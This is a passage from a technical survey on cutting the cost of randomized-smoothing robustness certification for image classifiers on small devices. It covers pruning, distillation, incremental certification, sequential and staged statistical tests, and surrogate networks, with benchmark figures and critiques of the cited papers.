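| Weights removed | Accuracy on unperturbed images, HYDRA | Certified accuracy, HYDRA | Certified accuracy, smallest weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| 90% | 83.4% | 60.7% | 59.6% |
| 95% | 83.1% | 59.9% | 56.8% |
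| 99% | 77.1% | 54.4% | 44.1% |

A second network, WideResNet-28-4, lost only 0.8 points of certified accuracy at 95% and 7.3 points at 99%.

Pruning greatly reduces storage. VGG-16 takes 61 MB in 32-bit numbers. With 99% of its weights removed, and one byte for the value and one for the position of each remaining weight, it would take about 0.3 MB and fit on a microcontroller. Sehwag and colleagues found that storing their pruned networks in 8 bits lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

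The saving in time is much less certain, because the zeros are scattered through the network and ordinary software multiplies by them anyway. Removing whole filters, the groups of weights that each produce one output channel, would make the network run faster on any chip, but it lowers accuracy more. In a test with adversarial training rather than smoothing, removing half of VGG-16's filters cut accuracy under attack from 51% to 38%, even with HYDRA, while removing 90% of the individual weights lowered it by only about 2 points. A device that has to run the network 1,000 times therefore benefits less from HYDRA than one would expect from the compression figures, unless its chip can skip zeros.

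Sehwag and colleagues also pruned a VGG-16 trained without noise. They removed half of its weights, chosen to make the remaining network stable under noise, and left the other weights unchanged. The pruned network had a certified accuracy of 53.0%, which is 8 points below the noise-trained network but much higher than ordinary smoothing usually achieves on a network trained without noise.

### Distilling a large network into a small one

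Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Certified Robustness Transfer, a method from Vaishnavi and colleagues, uses a teacher already trained for smoothing. The device still runs the student on many noisy copies of each input and takes a vote, whereas the surrogates in a later section replace the vote.

Each training step adds Gaussian noise to a batch of images and shows the same noisy copies to both networks. The loss is the average distance between their outputs,

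L = (1/m) Σ ‖z_T(x_i + η_i) − z_S(x_i + η_i)‖,

where m is the number of images in the batch, η_i is the noise added to image x_i, and z_T and z_S are the class probabilities that the teacher and student produce. The loss uses no labels.

The student's average confidence in the correct class under noise equals the teacher's minus the gap between them, so closing the gap makes the student nearly as confident as the teacher. This argument does not certify the student on new images, because it covers only the training images and concerns confidence, while certification counts votes.

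The next table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. A ResNet-110 trained with SmoothMix was the teacher.

| Network and training | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, SmoothMix (teacher) | 65.0% | 57.7% | 50.0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 23.5% |
| RegNetX, SmoothMix | 64.8% | 57.5% | 50.0% | 42.6% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| RegNetX, student | 65.4% | 58.2% | 50.9% | 43.7% | 36.8% | 24.2% |
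| ResNeXt, SmoothMix | 63.9% | 56.8% | 48.8% | 40.8% | 33.3% | 20.8% |
| ResNeXt, student | 64.9% | 57.8% | 50.6% | 43.4% | 36.5% | 23.9% |

Both students did slightly better than their teacher at every radius from 0.25 up. The biggest gain was for a vision transformer, a type of network that trained poorly with SmoothMix. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 37.2% to 46.1%.

Training the students was about eight times faster on average than training the same networks with SmoothMix. Three students took 11.7 hours on one graphics card, compared with 96.2 hours. If the teacher's 19 hours are included, training was closer to three times faster. A developer who updates an app's model regularly can keep reusing the teacher, or use each student to teach the next. After three generations of students teaching students at σ = 0.25, the average certified radius was 0.559, compared with 0.550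 for the original teacher.

Plain noise training is about as fast as distillation but gives weaker certificates. At σ = 0.25, training RegNetX with plain noise took 3.1 hours, and the network certified 50.3% of images at radius 0.5. Distillation took 3.4 hours and raised this to 59.4%, but accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 80.5% to 77.9%. In the running example, a student as good as the RegNetX in the table would certify about 43% of images at radius 0.5 with 100 passes, which is about the share that a network trained with plain noise certifies with 1,000 passes.

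It is not clear that a SqueezeNet could become such a student. Vaishnavi and colleagues wanted to speed up training, not to compress networks, and they used a ResNet-20 to teach a larger ResNet-110 rather than distilling a large ResNet into a smaller one. The student reached an average radius of 0.540, above its teacher's 0.522 but below the 0.550 from direct training.

On ImageNet, students performed about as well as their teachers. A ResNet-50 taught by a SmoothAdv ResNet-18 reached 0.684, the same as its teacher, while direct training reached 0.820. A strong teacher is therefore essential, but a small student may lack the capacity to imitate it. In earlier work cited in the paper, distilling a large network into a small one made the small one more resistant to attacks, but that work did not compute certificates.

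Some of the larger gains reported for compression apply to a different kind of certificate. *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (2022) reports that pruning raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 24.5%, using a verifier that calculates bounds through the network's layers. Pruning made those bounds tighter. Smoothing uses only the network's votes, so it does not benefit in the same way. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also study certificates that need no sampling, and use distillation to improve them.

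### Denoisers and ensembles make each pass slower

Some methods improve certified accuracy by adding computation to every pass. Denoised smoothing puts a second network in front of the classifier to remove the noise, so a developer can certify an existing classifier without retraining it. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the denoiser is typically a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, say that denoisers need little computation. That may be true compared with retraining a large classifier, but the device would have to run the denoiser on every noisy copy. Diffusion models often have tens of millions of weights even for small images, while SqueezeNet has about one million.

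An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks on each noisy copy. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, an ensemble certified 48.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, against 41.4% for a single network. Without shortcuts, an ensemble of ten networks of the same size needs ten times the computation of one network for each noisy copy. Yet Lin and colleagues list slightly less time for the ensemble, 9.2 seconds against 9.8, which suggests that it used smaller networks or skipped much of the computation. The next section covers rules for skipping computation.

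A developer could instead train a single small student, using the ensemble or the denoiser with its classifier as the teacher. This should be possible because Certified Robustness Transfer needs only the teacher's class probabilities. The extra computation would then stay on the server.

### Reusing the original network's certificates

*Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) raises the concern that a student may disagree with its teacher near images the teacher classifies correctly. It is safest to repeat the whole certification for the compressed network. At 100,000 passes per image, comparing dozens of compressed versions this way becomes slow.

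Incremental Randomized Smoothing, the method of Ugare and colleagues, reduces this work by measuring how often the two networks disagree:

1. Certify the original network in the usual way. For each test image, store the top class, the lower bound on p_A, the random seeds that produced the noise, and the network's answer on each noisy copy.
2. Recreate some of the same noisy copies from the seeds and run the compressed network on them.
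3. Count the disagreements and use the Clopper–Pearson method to compute an upper bound, ζ, on the true rate of disagreement.
4. Subtract ζ from the stored bound. If the result is above one half, the compressed network has a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_A − ζ).

If the compressed network fails to return class A on a noisy copy, then either the original network also failed to return it or the two networks disagreed. The compressed network's failure rate is therefore at most (1 − p_A) + ζ. Each of the two bounds has a probability of at most 0.001 of being wrong, so the probability that at least one is wrong is at most 0.002.

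The method saves passes because estimates of a proportion near zero vary less from sample to sample than estimates of one near 0.5. If two networks almost never disagree, nearly every sample shows no disagreements, whereas the count for a class that gets half the votes can vary noticeably by chance. In an example from Ugare and colleagues, estimating a proportion of 0.5 takes 216,900 passes, while estimating 0.05 to the same precision takes 41,500.

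This advantage disappears when p_A is close to 1. The vote is then just as easy to estimate, and subtracting even a small ζ greatly reduces the radius because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. For CIFAR-10 images with a stored bound above 0.99, the method therefore counts the compressed network's votes directly instead of reusing the old result.

### Speed-ups and failures

Ugare and colleagues tested ResNet-20 and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 500 images each. They compared the time needed to reach the same average certified radius with and without the stored results. The largest speed-up in the main test was 4.1 times, for an 8-bit ResNet-110 at σ = 1, where certification took 0.71 hours instead of 2.91. On ImageNet, the speed-up in the same test was only 1.24 to 1.33 times.

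The speed-ups were smaller at the running example's noise level of 0.5. These figures are for an original certification with 10,000 passes. Pruning here means removing the smallest weights without retraining.

| Network | 8-bit | 5% pruned | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 1.77× | 1.63× | 1.39× | 1.13× |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 1.77× | 1.83× | 1.60× | 1.23× |
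| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.19× | 1.19× | 1.04× | 0.87× |

The last entry is a slowdown because pruning 20% of the ImageNet network raised the average ζ to 0.09, compared with 0.006 for 8-bit numbers, and subtracting that much removed the benefit. The method also stops helping when the developer can run many passes. In one test, certifying the compressed network from scratch gave a larger radius once it ran more than about 70% as many passes as the original. The method is more useful with more noise, because fewer images then have a p_A close to 1.

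The 8-bit results may be too favourable. Ugare and colleagues used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which normally converts a network's fully connected layers and leaves its convolutions in floating point. A ResNet consists almost entirely of convolutions, so the 8-bit networks may have been nearly identical to the originals. The integer-only networks in the previous section could produce predictions that differ from their originals' more often. The differences are likely to be far more frequent for networks with 90% of their weights removed, or for student networks with a different design, and a developer should certify those from scratch.

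### A numerical example

Suppose a server has run the original SqueezeNet on 100,000 noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.5, and the network returned the top class for 90,000 of them. The stored bound on p_A is 0.897, which gives a radius of 0.63. The developer now runs an 8-bit version on the first 5,000 of those copies.

If the two versions disagree on 5 copies, ζ is 0.0033, the new bound is 0.894 and the radius is 0.62. Assuming the 8-bit version also wins 90% of the votes, certifying the same radius from scratch would take about 20,000 passes, four times as many. The gain in radius is small, since 5,000 passes from scratch would certify a radius of 0.61.

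If the developer prunes the network instead and finds 100 disagreements, ζ rises to 0.027, the new bound is 0.870 and the radius falls to 0.56. If the top class still gets 90% of the pruned network's votes, reusing the stored result gives a smaller radius than certifying without it.

All these radii are above the running example's target of 0.5. A developer who only needs certified accuracy at that radius can run 1,000 passes per image without using the stored results. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images this way would take about 17 minutes at the 0.1 ms per pass that Lin and colleagues measured for ResNet-110 on an A100. Incremental Randomized Smoothing is more useful for comparing many similar networks over a range of radii.

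### What to do before release and on the device

The developer should train the teacher, distill, prune and quantize on a server, and measure certified accuracy on the test set there too, using the final compressed network with the same number formats as on the device. The device only has to run this network and take the vote, even if it certifies its own inputs.

Incremental Randomized Smoothing cannot shorten that vote for a new photograph, because it needs a stored bound for the exact input. Creating one would require first running the larger network on thousands of noisy copies of the photograph. Ugare and colleagues suggest distributing the stored results with a network so that others can adapt it to their own hardware and certify it again, but this works only for the images in the original test set.

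## Stopping the sampling early without losing the guarantee

Most inputs need only a small part of a fixed budget of noisy passes. In the running example, 60 passes that all return the same class are enough to confirm a radius of 0.5, so a device that runs all 1,000 does 940 unnecessary passes. Stopping early keeps the guarantee only if the statistical test accounts for early stopping. With such a test, the Pi would average roughly 300 to 430 passes instead of 1,000 and would certify almost as many images. The longest runs get no shorter, though, and an attacker who has the model's weights can cause them.

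### How repeated checks produce false certificates

The Clopper–Pearson guarantee covers a single check, made after a number of passes fixed in advance. Suppose the Pi instead checks after 40 passes, and again after 54 and 67 if the count falls short. Take an image whose p_A is just under the required 84.1%, so a certificate for radius 0.5 would be false.

| Passes | Misses allowed | Chance of passing this check alone | Chance of a false certificate so far |
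|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 54 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0017 |
| 67 | 2 | 0.0009 | 0.0021 |

Each check alone stays within the allowed failure probability of 0.001, but running three checks on the same image doubles the failure probability. A device that checked after every pass would reach a failure probability of roughly 1% by 1,000 passes and 3% by 100,000. With no limit on the number of passes, a false certificate for an image this close to the threshold becomes almost certain.

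The same rule stops a device from extending an inconclusive test. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) points out that if 100,000 passes are inconclusive, the device cannot simply run more, because it has already used up its allowed failure probability.

One of the comparison methods in *RRISE* runs up to 10,000 passes in steps of 1,000 and stops once a rough formula predicts that more passes would barely increase the radius. It then computes an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound from the passes it has run. Because the votes influence when it stops, the stated failure probability no longer strictly applies. With at most ten checks the error is probably small, but a designer who copied the method would not have a sound certificate.

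### Setting the budget from a pilot run

One way round the problem is to decide on the number of passes after a short pilot run. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, start from a full budget of 100,000 passes and a loss of radius that the designer is willing to accept, such as 0.05. Their method, Input-Specific Sampling, works as follows:

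1. Before release, compute a table that gives, for each possible p_A, the fewest passes that would certify a radius within 0.05 of the full-budget one.
2. For each input, run a pilot of 1,000 passes and compute a range that very probably contains p_A.
3. Look up both ends of the range in the table and take the larger number of passes.
4. Run the remaining passes and compute the radius in the usual way.

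The table does not depend on the network and takes less than a second to compute, so a developer could ship it with an app. At σ = 0.5, it would give about 2,000 passes for p_A = 0.9, 7,000 for p_A = 0.99, and 67,000 for an input that the network classifies the same way every time. The easiest inputs get the most passes because they lose the most radius when the sample is small.

On ImageNet, the method used an average of 33,000 passes at σ = 0.5 and 26,000 at σ = 1. Certifying 500 images took 317 and 250 minutes respectively instead of 962, which is three to four times faster. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the average was about 21,800 passes. Giving every ImageNet image 33,000 passes would have taken just as long, but the average radius would have been 0.770 instead of 0.794, and one image's radius would have been 0.14 smaller.

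The cap of 0.05 assumes that the share of wins matches p_A, so an input with an unlucky count can lose more. The statistics are also flawed because the final count includes the pilot passes that determined how long to run. The pilot makes up half the sample for an input that gets only 2,000 passes. A strict version would use the pilot to choose the class and the budget, then count only fresh passes. That adds 1,000 passes per input, about 5% of the CIFAR-10 average.

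Input-Specific Sampling is a poor choice for a device that only needs to confirm a modest radius, because it runs fewer passes on the inputs that are hard to certify. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, Chen and colleagues certified 46.8% of images at radius 0.5 with this method and 47.8% when they gave every image 22,000 passes.

### Testing a fixed radius in stages

When the designer has chosen the radius in advance, the device can start with a small test and move on to a larger one only if the result is unclear. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* uses four stages, after 100 passes that choose the class. At each stage, the device does the following:

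1. Run a fresh set of passes, ignoring all earlier ones.
2. Compute a lower bound on p_A with a quarter of the failure probability, α/4. If it is high enough for the target radius, issue the certificate and stop.
3. Compute an upper bound on p_A. If even that is too low for the target radius, give up and stop.
4. Otherwise go on to the next stage, or abstain if this was the last.

Each of the four stages has at most an α/4 chance of producing a false certificate, so the total chance is at most α. Giving up too soon can only leave an input uncertified when more sampling would have certified it. The paper limits the chance of this to 0.001 over all stages. Its last stage has 120,000 passes instead of the usual 100,000, which makes up for the stricter limit of α/4 per stage.

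The table shows how this worked for a single ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain noise. The noise level and the target radius were both 0.25, so the threshold for p_A was 84.1%, as in the running example.

| Fresh passes in the stage | Images decided here | Total passes for such an image |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75.4% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 16.0% | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 5.6% | 11,200 |
| 120,000 | 3.0% | 131,200 |

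Sampling took about 4,900 passes on average, 20 times fewer than the standard 100,000. The saving was 34-fold for a network trained to give consistent answers under noise, and 55-fold for an ensemble of ten such networks.

The 3% of images that reached the last stage used 80% of all passes. Without that stage, the average would fall to about 1,300 passes, and fewer than 2% of images would lose their certificate.

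The saving shrinks when the target radius is large compared with the noise. At radius 0.75, three times the noise level σ, the single networks needed only five to six times fewer passes than usual. Even 1,000 unanimous passes cannot confirm a radius of 3σ, so the first two stages can reject inputs but not certify them.

### Skipping most of an ensemble

The same paper describes a second shortcut, which applies to ensembles. The developer ranks the member networks by accuracy on noisy images. The device runs them in that order, and if the first few all choose the same class, it averages their outputs and skips the rest. This does not weaken the guarantee, because it holds for any base classifier.

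With an ensemble of ten ResNet-110s at σ = 0.25, stopping when the first five networks agreed made certification 1.6 times faster and left the average certified radius at 0.583. Stopping when the first two agreed made it 3.25 times faster and reduced the radius to 0.576, still above the 0.546 of a single network. Combining the five-network rule with staged testing made certification up to 67 times faster.

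Even with the two-network rule, each noisy copy needs about three network runs on average, and the device has to store all ten networks. The extra certified accuracy may not justify this. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5, ten networks with plain noise training certified 49.8% of images, and one such network certified 42.2%. A single network trained for consistency certified 48.8%, which is most of the same improvement, without slowing the device.

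### Betting against a low vote share

Staged testing wastes information because each stage discards the passes before it. A *confidence sequence* avoids this by giving a new range for p_A after every pass, with a probability of at most α that any of these ranges misses the true value. The device can therefore check the range after every pass and stop at any point.

Voráček builds confidence sequences in two ways. The simpler one computes ordinary confidence bounds after 2, 4, 8, 16 passes and so on, with allowed error probabilities of α/2, α/6, α/12, α/20 and so on. These probabilities never add up to more than α, however long the sequence runs. Between checks, the latest bounds remain valid.

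The other construction is a betting game. To test whether p_A could be as low as 84.1%, the device starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on every pass. It puts a share q of its money on a win, meaning that the pass returns class A, and the rest on a miss. The payouts would make the game fair if p_A were exactly 84.1%:

- A win multiplies the money by q/0.841.
- A miss multiplies it by (1 − q)/0.159.

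In a fair game, the expected amount of money never changes, whatever the bets. By Ville's inequality, the chance of *ever* multiplying the stake by 1,000 is therefore at most 1 in 1,000. If the device multiplies its stake by 1,000, it can conclude with α = 0.001 that the game is not fair. If it has also won more than 84.1% of its passes, it can rule out every lower value of p_A and issue the certificate.

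To make its money grow quickly when p_A is higher, the device bases each bet on its past results. After H wins in t passes, it sets q = (H + ½)/(t + 1). The added half keeps it from betting everything on one outcome and losing all its money the first time the other occurs. On the first pass q is 0.5, so even a win cuts the money to 0.59. If the device keeps winning, q reaches 0.875 on the fourth pass and the money begins to grow. It passes 1,000 after 55 straight wins.

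A test fixed at 40 passes succeeds only if all 40 are wins. A test that can stop at any time needs 15 more passes in the best case, but one miss does not ruin it. Once q is around 0.95, a miss loses about two thirds of the money, and nine or ten further wins earn it back.

The number of passes depends mainly on how far p_A is from the threshold. In the running example, the betting test would take on average about 70 passes for p_A = 0.99, 170 for 0.95, 720 for 0.9 and nearly 9,000 for 0.86. Close to the threshold, halving the distance roughly quadruples the number of passes. Voráček proves that the doubling construction is optimal up to a constant factor. The betting test is slightly worse in theory for very long runs, but usually needed fewer passes in his experiments.

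This test is easy to run on a small chip. The amount of money depends only on the numbers of wins and passes, so the developer can compute in advance how many wins are enough after each pass. For runs of up to 1,000 passes, this table holds 1,000 two-byte numbers, or 2 KB. The device only has to compare its count of wins with the table. It uses a second table to decide when to give up.

The game also works when a device needs only the smoothed classifier's answer and no radius, with the threshold set to one half. If the device has already chosen the class from a run on the clean image, 13 unanimous passes are enough, and an input with p_A = 0.9 needs about 24 passes on average.

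Checking after every pass conflicts with batching, since all the copies in a batch finish together. Voráček used batches of 100 and filled them with copies of many images, favouring undecided images with the fewest passes. A phone that has just taken one photograph has no other images to mix in, but it can run batches of noisy copies of that photograph and check after each batch, which wastes at most one batch. A Pi or a microcontroller gains little from batching and can check more often.

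### Why the reported savings differ so much

Voráček compared his methods with staged testing by the average number of passes each needed to decide whether an image is certifiable at a given radius. He ran the comparison on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, using the WideResNet-40-2 network.

| Radius | Staged testing | Doubling | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
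| 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

Repeating the experiment with a retrained network raised the average number of passes betting needed at radius 0.5 from 531 to 2,206. A few images close to the threshold can dominate this average, and retraining changes which images those are. Across both networks, staged testing needed 1.2 to 3.7 times as many passes as betting.

Stopping early saves far less when the task is to *measure* p_A precisely. In the same paper, each of Voráček's methods took about 200,000 passes per image, twice the standard budget, to narrow the range for p_A to a width of 0.01. A width of 0.03 took about 21,000 passes.

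The pilot method performed less well in independent measurements than in the original paper. Lin and colleagues timed several methods on an A100 server card, with noise-trained networks at σ = 0.5.

| Method | CIFAR-10 time | Certified at radius 0.5 | ImageNet time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 100,000 passes | 9.8 s | 41.4% | 123.5 s |
| Input-Specific Sampling | 6.6 s | 39.3% | 109.9 s |
| Betting | 1.2 s | 40.9% | 24.9 s |

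Input-Specific Sampling was only 1.5 times faster than fixed sampling on CIFAR-10, although Chen and colleagues had cut the number of passes more than fourfold there. Betting was about eight times faster than fixed sampling. Its 1.2 seconds is about 12,000 passes at the A100's speed of 0.1 ms per pass, far more than Voráček needed to decide a single radius. Lin and colleagues report results at several radii for each method but do not explain in the main text when the betting run stopped, so their figure may not reflect what a device with one target radius would save.

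The savings in *RRISE* are smaller still. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, with a budget of 10,000 passes, a pilot method used 5,883 passes on average, and the early-stopping method with the flawed bound used 7,281. Both aimed to stay within about 1% of the full-budget radius, which leaves little room to stop early. Chen and colleagues found the same effect on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, where allowing a 5% loss of radius cut the passes to 35% of the budget, but allowing only 1% cut them to 71%. The *RRISE* test also used a failure probability of 0.25, so its pass counts are a poor guide for a device that needs 0.001. Because its early-stopping method uses no confidence sequence, the result is also weak evidence about betting methods.

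The usefulness of a speed-up also depends on the starting budget. A 20-fold reduction from 100,000 passes still leaves about 5,000, five times the fixed budget of 1,000 suggested for the Pi in an earlier section. Judging a claimed speed-up therefore requires the average number of passes, the target radius and the noise level.

### Staged testing on the Raspberry Pi

For the SqueezeNet example, two stages of 100 and 1,000 passes are a reasonable design. The Pi chooses the class with one pass on the clean image, and each stage gets half of α, or 0.0005.

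1. Run 100 noisy passes. With 96 or more wins, certify radius 0.5. With 71 or fewer, give up.
2. Otherwise run 1,000 fresh passes. Certify with 879 or more wins, and abstain with fewer.

Splitting α hardly matters here, since it raises the number of wins needed by only one in the first stage and two in the second.

An image with p_A = 0.99 almost always passes the first stage and takes 0.7 seconds. The average time depends on how many images fall between the two limits. About a third would go on to the second stage, based on the certified accuracies that *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* gives for plain noise training at σ = 0.5 and allowing for misclassified images. The table compares this design with others at 6.9 ms per pass. The averages are rough, and the certified accuracies are estimated as in earlier sections.

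| Design | Average passes | Average time | Longest time | Estimated certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 passes, fixed | 1,000 | 6.9 s | 6.9 s | 42% |
| Betting, at most 1,000 passes | 300 | 2 s | 6.9 s | 41% |
| Stages of 100 and 1,000 | 430 | 3 s | 7.6 s | 42% |
| Stages of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 | 1,400 | 10 s | 77 s | 45% |
| Stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 | 5,300 | 37 s | 15 min | 46% |

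Betting is the fastest but certifies slightly fewer images, because it needs about 892 wins by the thousandth pass, while the fixed test needs 877. Adding a 10,000-pass stage certifies about 3 more images per hundred but triples the average time. That might suit a device that sorts photographs overnight, but 77 seconds is too long to wait at a door lock.

### Inputs designed to use the whole budget

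An attacker who has the weights can make the device take much longer than average. They can run the vote on their own computer and adjust an image until its p_A is close to 84.1%. The early stages then have too few samples to show whether the image qualifies, so the device runs every stage. With all four stages, one such image takes about 131,000 passes, 25 times the average.

That takes 15 minutes and about 5,400 joules on the Pi. On the phone assumed earlier, it would take more than two minutes and use about 1.9% of the battery. On a Cortex-M4 running the benchmark's CIFAR-10 network, a single image would take over six hours and use nearly half the energy in a coin cell.

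A confidence sequence with no limit is even more exposed. If p_A is exactly at the threshold, the test will almost certainly never end.

The certified radius gives partial protection against an attacker who can only perturb someone else's image, but none against one who supplies the whole image. A perturbation of length d reduces the true radius by at most d. An image with p_A = 0.99 has a true radius of 1.16 at σ = 0.5, so an attacker would need a perturbation of length at least 0.66 to bring the radius down to the 0.5 threshold.

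The device therefore needs a hard cap on passes, after which it abstains. The cap cannot create a false certificate because it can only withhold one. With stages of 100 and 1,000 passes, the worst image takes 1,101 passes, about 2.6 times the average, so the attacker gains little. A device with a deadline, such as a camera that must finish each frame in 33 ms, needs a cap low enough to meet it. Early stopping then saves energy but does not let the device use a slower network.

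A battery-powered device needs a limit on passes per hour or per day as well as a cap on each image, because an attacker can send thousands of images. After reaching that limit, the device could lower the cap to about 100 passes per image, which is still enough to certify most clear-cut images. If it refused all inputs instead, the attacker would have shut it down. Both staged testing and betting allow the lower cap without changing α. A staged test can skip its later stages, and a betting test can stop at any point, even one that depends on the battery level or the chip's temperature.

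## Training one network to predict the outcome of the vote

A surrogate is a network that predicts the vote on an image's noisy copies from a single pass on the clean image. Unlike the distilled students described earlier, it doesn't need the copies themselves. On the Raspberry Pi, that pass would take about 7 milliseconds, compared with 7 seconds for a 1,000-pass certificate. However, the surrogates described here have either no guarantee or one that covers only unperturbed images. ProxC, a related method that draws noise once, has a guarantee that holds under attack, but the guarantee limits only the average error rate.

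### Learning from stored vote counts

In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) trained surrogates for CIFAR-10. They ran 100,000 noisy passes of the base classifier on each training image, stored the share of passes that returned each class, and trained a ResNet to predict those shares from the clean image. The sampling took 180 to 190 hours. Training the surrogate then took 15 to 70 minutes on one V100 graphics card.

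Their method certifies a new image in three steps:

1. Run 100 noisy passes of the base classifier to choose the class.
2. Run the surrogate once and multiply its predicted shares by 100,000, as if they were real vote counts.
3. If both networks favour the same class, compute the Clopper–Pearson bound from the predicted count and return the radius.

They report that certification became nearly 600 times faster. An ordinary 100,000-pass certificate took up to 11.5 seconds on their hardware, so the faster method would take about 0.02 seconds. The average certified radius was only 5% to 10% smaller than with the full vote, while an ordinary 100-pass vote reduced it by more than half.

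The extra radius has no statistical support, though. The Clopper–Pearson bound corrects for chance in sampling, and the surrogate predicts the votes without sampling them. Suppose it predicts a share of 99% for an image whose true p_A is 0.9. The method would treat this as 99,000 wins in 100,000 passes and certify a radius of 1.14 at σ = 0.5, when the true radius is 0.64. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogate overestimates some radii and underestimates others, but the method puts no limit on how often or by how much.

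Predicting the vote also saves a small device less time than the headline figure, because the Pi would still need 0.7 seconds for the 100 passes that choose the class. By the earlier estimate, those same passes could produce a sound certificate for about a third of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5.

### Measuring the surrogate's errors with RRISE

*RRISE* adds a correction for the surrogate's mistakes. The surrogate is a copy of the base classifier with only its last layer retrained, so a device could store both networks in little more space than one. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the stored shares and the surrogate's predictions,

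L = −Σ p̂_k log q_k,

where p̂_k is the share of noisy passes that returned class k and q_k is the probability the surrogate gives that class. The stored shares contain sampling errors, but the loss is linear in them, so the errors cancel on average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, the loss that Bhardwaj and colleagues used, is not linear and introduces a small bias.

The correction comes from *conformal calibration*, which uses a model's errors on a set of held-out examples to limit its likely error on the next one. The developer does this once:

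1. Run the surrogate on M images that played no part in its training. For each, note the top class and its predicted probability q.
2. Run the base classifier on noisy copies of the same image and compute a lower bound on that class's true share of the vote. This bound has a failure probability of β.
3. Subtract the bound from q to get the amount by which the surrogate may have overestimated.
4. Sort these differences from smallest to largest. The offset δ is the one at position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up, or zero if that difference is negative.

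With 1,000 calibration images and γ = 0.249, for example, δ is the 752nd smallest difference. The device then runs the surrogate once per image and certifies the radius σΦ⁻¹(q − δ) if q − δ is above one half.

If a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the same difference computed for it is equally likely to take any rank among the M + 1 differences, so it exceeds δ with probability at most γ. The lower bound on the vote share fails with probability at most β. When the difference is no more than δ and the lower bound holds, q − δ is no higher than the class's true share. If q − δ is also above one half, the class has a true majority, so it is the smoothed classifier's answer.

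The total failure rate is thus at most β + γ, but only on average over images, which makes this a *marginal guarantee*. Ordinary smoothing gives a *pointwise guarantee*, meaning that for every image, including one designed by an attacker, the chance over fresh noise that the certificate is false is at most α. A surrogate that draws no noise always gives the same answer for the same image, so it can be wrong about a particular image every time and still satisfy a marginal guarantee if it is right about enough others.

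### How much radius a stricter failure rate leaves

The main comparison in *RRISE* covers four data sets: FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (images of the same size in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes). On all four, the surrogate's certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of that of a 10,000-pass vote. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 70.26% and the vote 70.88%.

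This is certified accuracy at radius zero, so an image counts even if its certified radius is tiny. The comparison allows a total failure rate of 0.25, so the surrogate may overstate the vote share for up to a quarter of images. The paper gives the offsets for stricter rates in an appendix. Each offset limits the radius the surrogate can certify, because q cannot exceed 1. The table adds that limit, calculated from the paper's noise levels of 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and 0.10 for CIFAR-100.

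| Total failure rate | CIFAR-10 offset | Largest possible radius | CIFAR-100 offset | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.57 | none |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.76 | none |

The appendix nevertheless lists the same certified accuracy at every failure rate, 70.26% for CIFAR-10 and 33.91% for CIFAR-100. By the paper's definition, certified accuracy must be zero when the offset exceeds one half, so these figures were apparently calculated without the offset. Other figures in the appendix allow a rough correction. At a 1% failure rate on CIFAR-10, 65.3% of images kept a positive radius and 84.1% of those were correctly classified, which gives a certified accuracy of about 55%. At 10% on CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives about 24%. The 0.84-point gap in the main comparison is for CIFAR-100,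 where the offset was 0.16, so the true gap is probably larger.

Ordinary voting can lower its failure rate with a much smaller loss of certified radius. With 10,000 passes, 90% of them returning the winning class, lowering the failure probability from 0.25 to 0.001 shrinks the radius by about 3%. The surrogate can't do the same, because its errors come from imperfect learning, and more passes during calibration would not remove them.

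In the running example, a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5 requires a vote share of 84.1%, so the offset must be below 0.159. If the offsets at this noise level were similar to those in the table, the surrogate would certify no images at a failure rate of 5% or 1%. Matching the example's failure rate of 0.001 would take at least 1,999 calibration images if β and γ were each 0.0005.

*RRISE* also tested Accelerated Smoothing on the harder data sets, after adding the same calibration. The reported certified accuracy fell to 17.8% on CIFAR-100 and 22.4% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 34.8% and 28.0% for voting. Even these figures are too high, because the offsets of 0.98 and 0.65 rule out every certificate.

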